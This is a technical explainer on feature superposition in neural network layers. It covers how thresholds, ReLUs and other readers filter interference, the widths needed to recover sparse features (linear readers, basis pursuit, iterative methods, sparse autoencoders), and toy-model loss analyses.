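When m is vastly larger than k, the required width approaches 2k ln m with the optimised threshold and 8k ln m with the midpoint threshold. At a given width, the optimised threshold therefore allows ln m to be four times as large, so a layer that can handle a million features with the midpoint threshold could in principle handle 10^24 with the optimised one. Real layers are far from this limit, and in the example the midpoint threshold needs only 1.7 times the width.

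### When the noise level changes

A bias stays fixed while the noise varies from input to input. The stored vector may also contain material that a given set of readers ignores, such as positional information or features that other readers use. Li and colleagues extend their read law to this case. The extra material increases the noise variance just as more active features would, but not the number of reads that must be right. If the features being read make up a quarter of the active directions, the required widths quadruple.

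If 150 other directions are active alongside the 50 features in the example, the noise doubles to 0.22, and a threshold of 0.621 lets through about 2,500 false positives per input. The best threshold rises to 0.98, which lets through about four false positives but misses nearly half of the active features. Filtering by threshold becomes much less accurate once the noise approaches a quarter of the signal.

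Most transformers rescale the stored vector before each layer, which makes the noise independent of k and so changes how a fixed bias behaves. The false-positive rate stays constant, but the miss rate varies with the number of active features. With RMSNorm, the version that Vompa considers, the stored vector has length √d, the noise is 1 and the signal is 9.05 for 50 active features. In these units, the threshold of 0.621 becomes 5.62. If the bias stays at −5.62 while k doubles to 100, the false-positive rate doesn't change, but the signal falls to 6.4 and the detector misses about 22% of active features.

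### Reading the AND of two features

A threshold can also combine features. The AND of two features is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues read it with the sum of the two feature directions, $w_i + w_j$. The read is near 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two are active, so the threshold should be between 1 and 2.

They ask how wide a layer must be to compute the AND of every pair of its features on the same input. When ln m is much larger than ln k, the answers are multiples of k ln m:

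| Requirement | Threshold at 3/2 | Optimised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong outputs approaches 0 | 16 k ln m | 4 k ln m |
| Probability that every output is right approaches 1 | 8 k ln m | 2 k ln m |

The choice of threshold accounts for a factor of four in each row. Pairs with one active feature far outnumber pairs with two, so the main risk is mistaking a pair with one active feature for a pair with two. A threshold at the midpoint, 1.5, leaves a margin of ½ against this error. As m grows relative to k, the best threshold moves towards 2, and the margin approaches 1. The required width is proportional to the inverse square of the margin, so doubling the margin divides the width by four.

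The factor of two between the rows arises because pairs share features. If one inactive feature has an exceptionally high read, it can produce false positives with many active partners at once. Such inputs are rare, but they contain so many errors that they dominate the average. In the most extreme simulation, with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁶⁴, all 4,096 sampled inputs were free of errors at a width where the calculated average was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ errors per input. The first row applies when each error adds to the total harm, and the second applies when a single error ruins the computation.

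In another simulation, Li and colleagues used 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, or about a trillion, at a width of 369,072. Every AND was correct for 3,984 of 4,096 inputs with a threshold set by the halfway rule, but for only two inputs with the midpoint. The midpoint needed only 1.30 to 1.46 times as much width to reach the same success rate, though, which is well below the limiting factor of four. At the other extreme, where ln m and ln k are nearly equal, all four requirements become 32 k ln k, so the choice of threshold does not matter to leading order.

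One fixed threshold is nearly as good as an adaptive one. Li and colleagues tested an idealised rule that picks the best threshold for each input after seeing all the reads. It needed only 2% to 7% less width than the fixed halfway rule to reach a 50% success rate.

Computing AND directly also requires a wider layer than first detecting the individual features and then combining the clean results. For m = k⁴, detecting features takes a width of 18 k ln k, while reading every AND directly takes 50 k ln k. A single threshold on the sum has to allow for unusually low reads from two active features and for an unusually high read from one.

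### What a ReLU does differently

A hard threshold outputs 0 or 1. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent cannot train it directly. A ReLU outputs the amount by which the read exceeds the threshold, so it can pass on graded values but also lets some noise through.

A ReLU can set negative interference on inactive features to zero without a bias, as with the three directions at 120°. Shi and colleagues calculate the gain for two features stored in one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. If each feature is independently active with probability p, errors occur only when both are active and cancel, which happens with probability p². With p = 0.01, the ReLU readers explain about 99% of the variance in the feature values. The best linear readers explain only half at any level of sparsity.

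This arrangement relies on directions that make the interference negative. With random directions, about half of the inactive reads are positive, and a ReLU alone leaves these unchanged. It also sets the negative reads to zero, so they can't cancel the positive ones later. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) describes the result as a systematic drift, because interference that averaged zero before the ReLU has a positive average after it. With noise of 0.110, the average output of an inactive feature becomes 0.044.

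A negative bias removes most of this interference. Elhage and colleagues write that it can "convert small positive interferences into essentially being negative interferences", which the ReLU then sets to zero. A negative bias adds no error when no features are active, whereas a positive bias would produce a nonzero output. The table compares the total squared error per input in the million-feature layer when active features have the value 1.

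| Reader | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Output 0 for every feature | 50 |
| Tied linear reader | 12,200 |
| Best linear reader | 49.8 |
| Tied reader with ReLU, no bias | 6,100 |
| Tied reader with ReLU, threshold 0.43, output scaled by 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Tied reader with hard threshold at 0.621 | 0.025 |

The linear readers show again why superposition gains almost nothing without a nonlinear function. Adding a ReLU halves the tied reader's error. Adding a bias and a scale factor as well reduces it to 4% of the error that results from ignoring the stored vector.

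The threshold that minimises squared error for a ReLU is 0.43, well below the detector's 0.621. Nearly 50 inactive features per input still get past it, but most exceed it only slightly and add little to the total error. A higher threshold would shrink the active outputs further and require a larger scale factor, which would amplify the noise in them. That noise already accounts for most of the remaining error. The hard threshold avoids this noise by replacing every active read with exactly 1, but this works only because all active values in the example are the same.

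Elhage and colleagues found this combination of bias and larger weights in their toy model. When it stored five features in two dimensions as a pentagon, it learned slightly negative biases and directions longer than 1. The bias of −0.31 that suits unit directions leaves an active read at 0.69, and longer directions restore the lost signal. If each has length ℓ, a tied reader multiplies both signal and interference by ℓ², so the bias has to grow to −0.31ℓ² and the output is 0.69ℓ². This equals 1 when ℓ is 1.20. (The paper prints the compensating length as $1/(1-b_i)$. For a small bias, this expression matches ℓ² if $b_i$ stands for the size of the bias.)

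Full compensation is not always best, because larger weights also enlarge any interference that remains. The optimum in the table leaves active outputs at 0.96 on average. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports more shrinkage in a trained network that has to output the ReLU of each of 100 input features. When only one feature was active, its output rose with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, and the slope was almost the same for every feature. The paper's explanation is that each feature is active only 2% of the time, so a small error on the active features allows less interference in the much larger number of inactive ones.

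### What happens to weakly active features

A threshold that removes noise also removes weak signals from real features that are only slightly active. If a feature has value x, the detector finds it with probability Q((θ − x)/σ). The table uses a threshold θ of 0.621 and noise σ of 0.110.

| Value of the feature | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 95% |
| 1.0 | 99.97% |

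A ReLU also distorts the values it lets through. In the pentagon with compensated weights, a feature of value 1 produces the correct output, a feature of value 0.5 produces 0.28, and anything below 0.31 produces zero. Larger weights can correct the output at one feature value, but no scale factor can recover a read that the ReLU has set to zero.

More width lowers the noise and allows a lower threshold. If the smallest active value is ½ instead of 1 and the noise stays the same, the gap between active and inactive reads halves. Separating them then takes up to four times the width, or about 13,000 dimensions for the million-feature layer. No width is enough to separate every possible active value from an inactive one. Borobia and colleagues point out that as a feature's value approaches zero, the stored vector approaches the one for an inactive feature, so no reader can keep a guaranteed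 margin between the two. Detection is therefore well defined only with a lower limit on what counts as active.

The weak signal disappears from the reader's output but remains in the stored vector, where a reader with a lower threshold may still detect it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) tests this with a feature that a negative bias had hidden from its ReLU reader. Restoring the bias made the feature detectable again, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a random input with the feature scores higher than a random input without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The feature reached 0.946 when it was active alone with values between 0.2 and 1, but only 0.840 with unrelated features active in the background. Changing a bias moves the cutoff without changing the order of the reads, so if interference has pushed an inactive feature's read above an active one's, no threshold classifies both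 correctly.

### Which transformer readers have a threshold

The detector above corresponds most closely to a neuron in an MLP layer with a bias and a ReLU. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) traces the change from ReLU in the original transformer to GELU in BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. GELU is a smooth alternative that multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is below that input. Its output is close to zero for strongly negative inputs (about −0.004 at −3), so with a negative bias it acts as a gradual threshold.

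Many recent models use a different design, SwiGLU, and leave out the biases. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, in its April 2026 version, describes SwiGLU as the replacement for GELU. *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples and writes each layer without bias terms. *m3BERT* (2026), a multilingual text encoder, removes the biases from both attention and MLP layers because earlier work found that they add computation but barely improve performance.

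A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two reads of the stored vector after passing one of them through a smooth function:

$$(u \cdot h)\;\mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This shrinks small reads more than large ones. Suppose u and g both equal the feature's direction. An active feature then gives an output of 0.73, and a typical noise read of 0.11 gives 0.006, so the noise falls from 11% of the signal to less than 1%. Unlike a threshold, the product does not set small reads to zero. In the million-feature layer, the small outputs of the inactive features would still add up to a squared error of about 210 after the signal is rescaled to 1. That is far less than the tied linear reader's 12,200, but more than the 50 from ignoring the stored vector.

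A neuron without a bias can still have a threshold if the residual stream contains a component that is the same on every input. A gate direction g with a negative overlap with this component gets a constant negative offset, which works like a bias. Rescaling the stream multiplies the signal and this offset by the same factor, so the threshold stays at a fixed fraction of the signal even when the number of active features changes. An explicit bias is added after the rescaling, so its size relative to the signal varies.

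Such constant components do occur. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) found that residual-stream vectors from different texts point in partly the same direction in four sizes of GPT-2, as well as in GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) identified another source, a few coordinates that take enormous values at particular tokens, such as the first token of a text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the criterion for a massive activation as a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Attention concentrates on the tokens with these activations and copies nearly the same vector from them to every position, which adds a constant to its output. These findings show that an offset is available, but not that MLP neurons use it to filter interference.

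Attention heads read the stream differently, through linear projections that form queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine how much weight each earlier position gets, and the head adds up the values with those weights. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) writes the output as this weighted sum of linear reads from different positions. The softmax that produces the weights can suppress positions with low scores, but it does not set a threshold for individual features within a position. Interference in the values therefore passes through, although averaging over several positions can reduce it.

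A bias in the attention layer does not supply the missing threshold either. *BEFT* (2025) gives LLaMA-2 as an example of a model without attention biases, while *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) lists gpt-oss and GLM-4.5 among those that keep them. A bias on the values only adds a constant to the head's output, because no ReLU or similar function is applied before the head writes to the stream. Any interference the head copies therefore remains in the stream for later MLP layers to filter.

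## How much width different readers need

Some published estimates of how wide a layer must be for k active features out of m grow nearly as k², and others only as k, each multiplied by a logarithm. The estimates differ because some cover every possible input and others only most inputs, and because some give each feature its own reader while others use a procedure that works out all the features together.

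The required width grows as k or k² depending on how interference adds up. Typical interference is √(k/d), so keeping it below a fixed level takes a width d proportional to k. On the worst input, interference is of order k/√d, so d must be proportional to k².

The example throughout is a layer with m = 1,000,000 features, of which k = 50 are active. Each linear read must be within ε = ½ of the feature's true value. If features are 0 or 1, a threshold at the midpoint requires the same accuracy.

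### Linear readers that are accurate on every input

Garg and colleagues look for the smallest width at which m directions and m linear readers can be chosen so that every read is within ε of the true value. The same choice must meet this limit for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order k² ln m / ε² is enough and that, for a fixed ε, a width of order (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) is necessary.

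The proof that the larger width is enough uses tied readers and random directions whose coordinates are all ±1/√d.

1. If every two directions overlap by less than ε/k, then k active features can change a read by at most ε, even if all their contributions have the same sign.
2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded terms can stray from its mean. It shows that a given pair overlaps by more than ε/k with probability at most 2 exp(−dε²/2k²).
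3. There are about m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any of them overlaps too much is at most m² exp(−dε²/2k²). This falls to 1 at d = 4k² ln m / ε², and at that width a suitable set of directions must exist.

In the example, this gives 553,000 dimensions, more than half the number needed to give every feature its own dimension. The figure is pessimistic because the proof assumes that all 50 active features overlap the reader as much as the closest pair in the layer overlap each other. With random directions, the 50 features that overlap most with a typical reader have overlaps averaging about 4.3/√d in magnitude. Keeping their combined interference below ½ takes about 180,000 dimensions.

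The proof that a large width is necessary must cover every choice of directions and readers. It uses the m × m matrix of products $r_i \cdot w_j$, whose rank is at most d and whose diagonal entries are at least 1 − ε.

1. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a table with large diagonal entries and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features therefore contains two that interfere, meaning that one feature's reader picks up more than ε/k of the other.
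2. Draw a graph that joins every two features that interfere. Turán's theorem, which limits how many edges a graph can have without containing a large fully connected group, implies that this graph has many edges. At least one reader must then pick up more than ε/k from each of 2k other features.
3. At least k of those 2k contributions can be given the same sign by activating features with equal values. Activating these k features produces interference above ε, so the reader fails on that input.

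For the example, (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) is about 6,300, but an unknown constant multiplies it. The theorem also requires ε to exceed $k^{3/2}\sqrt{5/m}$, which is 0.79 here, so the theorem does not apply to a tolerance of ½.

A weaker limit with known constants follows from the Welch-type bound for untied readers. Scale every reader to return its own feature at full strength. For at least one reader, the squared interference coefficients then add up to at least m/d − 1. With a tolerance of ½, no k coefficients of the same sign can add up to 1 or more after this scaling. Fewer than k coefficients of each sign can therefore reach 1/k in magnitude, and the squares of these large coefficients add up to less than 2. The remaining coefficients contribute at most m/k². Together these limits give

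$$\frac{m}{d} - 1 < \frac{m}{k^2} + 2$$

so the example needs more than 2,480 dimensions. When m is much larger than k², the limit is close to k², which confirms the quadratic growth without any unknown constant.

### Linear readers that are accurate on most inputs

Vompa keeps the linear readers but drops the requirement that they work on every input. The set of active features is fixed before the directions are drawn at random. Feature values can have any joint distribution that does not depend on the directions, as long as none exceeds 1 in magnitude. With tied readers, interference then stays within its share of the tolerance on all m reads, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

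$$d \;\geq\; \frac{2k}{(1-\alpha)^2\,\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

Here α is the fraction of the tolerance reserved for noise that does not come from the listed features. Without such noise, α can be 0, and the example needs 7,650 dimensions for a 1% failure probability. Reserving half the tolerance (α = 0.5) would raise this to about 30,600.

The proof shows that interference on one read exceeds t with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/2k), then sums this bound over all m reads. The required width therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of reads. An MLP layer with 16,384 neurons makes one read per neuron, and checking 16,384 reads instead of a million lowers the required width only to about 6,000.

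The lemma averages over random sets of directions, whereas a trained network has one fixed set. Still, if random directions fail on any given input with probability at most 1%, at least one fixed set must fail on at most 1% of inputs.

The same tail bound explains the quadratic width. There are about 3 × 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 active features from a million, and 2⁵⁰ sign patterns for each choice. To cover all of these cases at once, their failure probabilities must sum to less than 1. This raises the logarithm in the formula from 19 to 591 and the width from 7,650 to about 237,000, which is less than half of the 553,000 dimensions from the pairwise argument. The growth is quadratic because the logarithm of the number of possible active sets is roughly k ln(m/k) + k, which multiplies a width already linear in k by another factor of about k.

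Vompa tested the typical-case theory in simulations with k from 2 to 24, m from 512 to 4,096, d from 64 to 512 and tolerances from 0.1 to 0.9, running 40,000 trials for each combination. The comparison included only settings with at least 100 failures, which kept the sampling error of the failure rate to about 10%. As failures became rarer, their observed rate approached an estimate that treats interference as normally distributed. For the million-feature example, that estimate gives a width of about 6,600, so the lemma's width is only about 16% more than necessary. The simulations used random directions, and Vompa describes the connection to language models as speculative.

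### Why thresholds do not rescue the worst case

In the million-feature layer, a width of 4,096 and the best threshold give about 0.025 errors per typical input. But Garg and colleagues prove that thresholds cannot substantially reduce the width needed for the worst case. When features are 0 or 1, the width must be at least of order (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) for every linear reader to be correct on every input with at most k of the m features active, even if each reader has its own threshold.

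We can scale each reader so that it returns 1 when only its own feature is active. Its threshold must then be below 1, or it would miss that feature. If the layer is too narrow, then by the earlier argument some reader receives more than 1/k from each of k other features. When those k features are active and the reader's own feature is not, the reader returns more than 1, which causes a false positive.

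The published proof covers only this positive case. If the k contributions are negative, they can hide an active feature. Replacing the cutoff 1/k with 2/k makes the argument work for both signs and changes only the unknown constant. The theorem's stated condition is k < √m, but the step that uses Alon's theorem requires m > k²(4k + 1). The example meets both conditions.

Adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not help either, because neither changes the order of the reads. ReLU also preserves this order, except that it makes all negative reads equal.

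Thresholds still help greatly on typical inputs, where interference in the million-feature layer is only about 0.11. Activating the 50 features with the largest positive overlaps with one reader produces interference of about 3.2, which no usable threshold can block. But this is one of about 10²³⁵ possible active sets, and random inputs almost never come close to it. If features occur roughly independently, training loss depends mainly on typical inputs. The worst case matters for guarantees and for inputs built to cause interference.

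Borobia and colleagues compute the exact worst-case limit for a particular set of directions. A linear read of an average of several stored vectors equals the average of their reads. A thresholded reader must therefore fail if some weighted average of inputs with its feature has the same stored vector as some weighted average of inputs without it. A linear programme finds the smallest number of active features at which this happens. In networks of width 400 trained on the fourth power of the error, the calculated limit was as low as 10.5, so at least one feature must fail on some input with 11 or fewer active features. The limit does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it does not measure the average error rate.

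### Working out all the features together

Compressed sensing avoids the quadratic growth by estimating all feature values jointly. Its best-known method, basis pursuit, looks for the list of values that reproduces the stored vector and has the smallest sum of absolute values:

$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_j |x_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_j w_j = h$$

Basis pursuit requires all m directions as input, but not which features are active. For suitable directions, including random ones, a width of order k ln(m/k) is enough to recover every input with at most k active features exactly. The feature values can be of any size, so basis pursuit also recovers features too weak to pass a threshold, provided the stored vector contains no other noise.

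The constants depend on whether one set of directions must work for every input. For a single given input, *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) proves that 2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4 + 1 random measurements suffice with high probability, or about 1,050 in the example. For every input at once, Rudelson and Vershynin's *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* proves a bound of approximately 11.7k(1.5 + ln(m/k)), or about 6,650 dimensions, ignoring a correction that vanishes as the problem grows. Requiring a 99% chance that a random set of directions works raises this to about 8,400. Earlier proofs had constants of 2,000 or more.

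Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, derive the exact constants in the limit of large k and m. Their formulas are

$$d \approx 2k\ln\frac{m}{d} \quad\text{(most inputs)}, \qquad d \approx 2e\,k\ln\frac{m}{d\sqrt{\pi}} \quad\text{(every input)}$$

where e is 2.718. Solving them gives about 720 dimensions for most inputs and 1,600 for every input. These are estimates, because the example is finite. The figure for every input is probably too low, since that formula approaches the true limit slowly from the optimistic side.

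Donoho and Tanner also explain that 2k + 1 random measurements, or 101 in the example, are enough to determine every input uniquely. But recovering an input from so few measurements would generally require searching through the possible active sets, and there are 10²³⁵ of them, which makes the search impossible.

| Reader | Inputs covered | Width in the example | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear readers | Every input | 237,000 is enough | Known |
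| Separate linear readers | Every input | More than 2,480 is necessary | Known |
| Separate linear readers, lower bound of Garg and colleagues | Every input | 6,300 times a constant is necessary | Unknown; at ε = ½, applies to the threshold version |
| Separate linear readers | A given input, with 99% probability | 7,650 is enough | Known |
| Basis pursuit | Every input | 6,650 is enough | Known, apart from a vanishing correction |
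| Basis pursuit | A given input, with high probability | 1,050 is enough | Known |
| Exhaustive search | Every input | 101 is enough | Known |

Without the unknown constant, covering every input would seem to take less width (6,300) than covering one given input (7,650). The linear widths also guarantee only that reads fall within ½ of the true values, whereas basis pursuit returns the values exactly. A layer of width 4,096 is wide enough for basis pursuit to succeed on typical inputs, but too narrow for all million linear reads to stay within ½ of the true values on most of those inputs.

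### Inputs that no reader can tell apart

A more powerful reader cannot recover information that is missing from the stored vector. The three directions at 120° add up to zero, so activating all three features equally gives the same stored vector as an empty input. More generally, adding the same amount to all three feature values leaves the stored vector unchanged. As Shi and colleagues emphasise, these directions are already spread as far apart as possible in a plane, so good spacing does not by itself prevent different inputs from producing the same stored vector.

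Whether a collision matters depends on which inputs can occur. If all values are nonnegative and at most two features are active, every input has a different stored vector. When features 1 and 2 both have the value 1, separate ReLU readers return only half of each value. A joint reader can recover both values from the tied reads of ½, ½ and −1. It subtracts the smallest read from all three and multiplies by ⅔, which gives 1, 1 and 0.

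Basis pursuit restricted to nonnegative values gives the same answer. Every list that fits has the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t), and the sum is smallest at t = 0, which gives (1, 1, 0). If values can be negative, (0, 0, −1) also fits, and basis pursuit returns it instead because its absolute values add up to 1 rather than 2.

In a larger layer, two inputs with at most k active features can be stored as the same vector only if some set of at most 2k feature directions is linearly dependent. Random directions avoid this once the width reaches 2k, but a little noise can still confuse inputs whose stored vectors are nearly the same. Proofs of sparse recovery often rule out such near matches with the restricted isometry property, which requires every combination of a few directions to have nearly the length it would have if they were orthogonal. Rudelson and Vershynin point out that this property is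 hard to check because the number of subsets of directions grows exponentially. Guarantees for random directions are therefore hard to extend to the directions in a trained network.

### Subtracting interference in steps

Iterative readers are a cheaper alternative to solving a full optimisation problem. They estimate the active features, subtract the estimated contributions from the stored vector, and read what remains, which is called the residual. Iterative hard thresholding does this for all features together:

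1. Read every feature and keep the k largest reads as estimates.
2. Multiply the directions by these estimates, add them up and subtract the sum from the stored vector.
3. Read the residual, add the new reads to the estimates and again keep the k largest.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

The table applies this method to the three directions 120° apart when features 1 and 2 have the value 1. Each step keeps two features and sets negative estimates to zero.

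| Round | Estimates | Reads of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½, ½, 0 | ¼, ¼, −½ |
| 2 | ¾, ¾, 0 | ⅛, ⅛, −¼ |
| 3 | ⅞, ⅞, 0 | 1/16, 1/16, −⅛ |

Each round halves the remaining error in the estimates. But if all three features are active with equal values, the stored vector is zero and the estimates stay at zero.

Matching pursuit instead subtracts one feature at a time, starting with the largest read. This works well when a few features are much stronger than the rest. In the earlier example with 49 active features of value 1 and one of value 10, the strong feature's read is typically off by 0.11. Subtracting it therefore removes about 99% of its contribution and lowers the noise in the reads of inactive features from 0.191 to 0.109. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits the values of all selected features after each step.

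These methods require the feature directions to be known. For trained networks, researchers often estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time. Its encoder estimates the feature values, and its decoder contains the feature directions. A TopK SAE reads the activations once and keeps the k largest feature values. Vompa argues that this single pass has the same limits as other linear readers, so it may miss features that an iterative method could recover.

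Vompa's IHT-SAE starts from the output of a TopK encoder and refines it with several rounds of iterative hard thresholding, using learned step sizes. MP-SAE, a related design, uses matching pursuit. It ideally needs one round for each of the k active features, so choosing the number of rounds requires knowing k. IHT-SAE can update all its estimates in each round, so its number of rounds does not depend on k.

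Vompa compared these designs on one layer of CLIP, an image encoder, and one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B. Every SAE had four times as many features as the layer had dimensions and kept at most 32 of them active. The table gives averages over three training runs. "Added loss" is the increase in the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
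|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.999 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.999 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 rounds | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.999 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.999 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 rounds | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.999 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, eight rounds of refinement cut the added loss by about 60%. On Qwen3-4B, four rounds made no clear difference and further rounds made the result worse, while MP-SAE cut the added loss by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely large feature values in the language model, which matching pursuit can subtract before it estimates the smaller ones. The improvements also need more computation. Each IHT round takes about as much as a full TopK pass, and 16 IHT rounds take as much as the 32 rounds of MP-SAE. Because the true features of these models are unknown, the results measure how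 well each SAE reconstructs activations, not whether it finds the right features.

Adjusting the values written for features can also compensate for interference. If interference would make an active feature of value 1 read as 0, writing it as 2 restores the read to 1 but also changes the interference in other reads. In synthetic data, Vompa optimised all the written values together for each input and found that single-step readers then identified the active features more reliably.

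A single MLP layer reads the residual stream only once, so the widths for separate linear readers apply to it. Several layers in sequence could estimate interference and subtract it, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can do this kind of iterative decoding. It is unknown how much trained language models use it.

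## When one more direction lowers the loss

Storing another feature lowers the loss if the feature benefit exceeds the interference its direction causes. Elhage and colleagues write the benefit and the interference as separate terms of the loss, starting with the version of their toy model without a ReLU.

### Why a linear model gains nothing beyond d features

For tied linear readers and independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the loss is proportional to

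$$L = \underbrace{\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2)^2}_{\text{feature benefit}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2}_{\text{interference}}$$

Elhage and colleagues adapted this formula from work by Saxe and colleagues on how linear networks learn. The directions can have any length. A feature with no direction contributes $I_i$ to the first sum, and one with a direction of length 1 contributes nothing, so the benefit of fully storing a feature is $I_i$. Each pair of features appears twice in the second sum because each interferes with reading the other.

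Suppose d features of importance 1 already fill the d dimensions at right angles, and the layer adds a feature of importance I along a direction of squared length a. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared overlaps of this direction with the d existing ones add up to a. The loss changes in three places:

- The benefit of the new feature lowers it by I(2a − a²).
- Interference in the new feature's own read raises it by Ia.
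- Interference in the existing reads raises it by a.

Adding the new feature changes the loss by (1 − I)a + Ia², which is positive for every a > 0 if I is at most 1. At full length (a = 1) and equal importance (I = 1), the feature brings a benefit of 1 and interference of 2, so the loss rises by 1. If the new feature is more important than an existing one, the loss is lowest when the new feature takes over that feature's dimension.

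This calculation leaves the existing directions where they are. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, give a short proof that covers every arrangement of equally important features. If the overlap matrix of the m directions has eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the loss is

$$L = m - \sum_i (2\lambda_i - \lambda_i^2)$$

The expression in brackets is at most 1, and it is 0 for a zero eigenvalue. At most d eigenvalues are nonzero, so the directions can lower the loss by at most d, which d orthogonal features already achieve. When importances differ, the Eckart–Young theorem on low-rank approximation implies that the loss is at least the sum of the m − d smallest importances. As before, sparsity only scales the whole loss.

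### How sparsity can change the balance

In a nonlinear model, sparsity can give the two terms different weights. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, study a network that has to output a weighted sum of the squares of its features, using fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron squares its read. If every feature has variance 1 and a weight of 1 in the target, the loss is

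$$L = (\kappa - 1)\sum_i (\lVert w_i\rVert^2 - 1)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

where κ is the average fourth power of a feature's value, or its kurtosis. The first sum measures how well the network reproduces true correlations between the features and the target. The second comes from what Scherlis and colleagues call hallucinated correlations, which the network's output contains but the target doesn't.

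For normally distributed features, κ is 3, both sums have weight 2, and the loss is twice that of the linear model. A sparse feature has rare but large values, so its κ is higher. If it is nonzero with probability p and its only two nonzero values are equal and opposite, κ is 1/p.

Repeating the calculation above, an extra feature of squared length a lowers this loss by

$$2(\kappa - 3)\,a - (\kappa - 1)\,a^2$$

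The benefit minus the interference is positive for a short enough direction whenever κ is above 3. At p = 0.05, κ is 20, and an extra feature stored at full length adds a benefit of 19 and interference of 4.

### The ReLU model, by number of active features

The toy model's loss has no such simple formula once it includes a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues instead group the inputs by how many features are active:

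$$L = (1-p)^m L_0 + p(1-p)^{m-1} L_1 + p^2(1-p)^{m-2} L_2 + \dots$$

Here $L_0$ is the loss on the empty input, $L_1$ is the total over all inputs with one active feature, and so on. On the empty input, every read equals its bias, so $L_0$ only penalises positive biases. If active features have the value 1, the one-active term is

$$L_1 = \sum_i I_i\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b_j)^2$$

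The sums again represent feature benefit and interference. But an overlap now adds to the loss only if it is still positive after adding the reader's bias. Negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, and neither do positive overlaps smaller than the magnitude of a negative bias.

The best bias may leave some interference. In the pentagon of unit directions, an input with one active feature has a squared error of 0.19 without a bias. A bias of −0.31 removes all the interference but leaves a squared error of 0.10 in the active feature's read. A bias of −0.21 leaves some interference but lowers the total squared error to 0.06.

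If a fixed number of features have unit directions and zero biases, the benefit term is constant, so the loss depends only on the positive overlaps. Elhage and colleagues compare this case to the Thomson problem in chemistry, which is to find how electric charges that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere.

When two or more features are active, interference also reaches the readouts of the active features, where a ReLU can't remove it without losing the signal. Overlaps that add no loss when one feature is active can therefore add loss when two are. But if features are independent and each is active with probability p, a given pair is active together with probability p², while the benefit of storing a feature is proportional to p. If interference adds no loss when only one feature is active, storing an extra feature that is sufficiently sparse lowers the total loss.

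Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner measure how much further a different nonlinearity can lower the loss. Their readers have no bias and raise each read to an odd power q of at least 3, which shrinks small reads far more than large ones. A linear model lowers the loss by an amount of order pd. When p is below about 1/d^q and there are more than d^q features, the power readers lower it by an amount of order pd^q. Up to a constant factor, this matches the reduction from giving d^q features a dimension each. For q = 3 and d = 10, that is 1,000 features, of which at most about one is active at a time. For less sparse features, the proven upper and lower limits are further apart, and simulations at widths 10 and 15 did not settle which is closer.

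### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case shows how sharing a dimension can lower the loss. A layer of width 1 has two independent features, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It can store feature 1 and ignore feature 2, or it can store both in opposite directions, +1 and −1, and read them with ReLUs and zero bias. If it stores both, the stored number is $h = x_1 - x_2$.

| Active features | Probability | Stored number | Outputs | Squared error |
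|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The average loss is 2p² from sharing and p from ignoring feature 2 and outputting 0 for it. Shi and colleagues compare the two and conclude that sharing has the lower loss when p is below ½.

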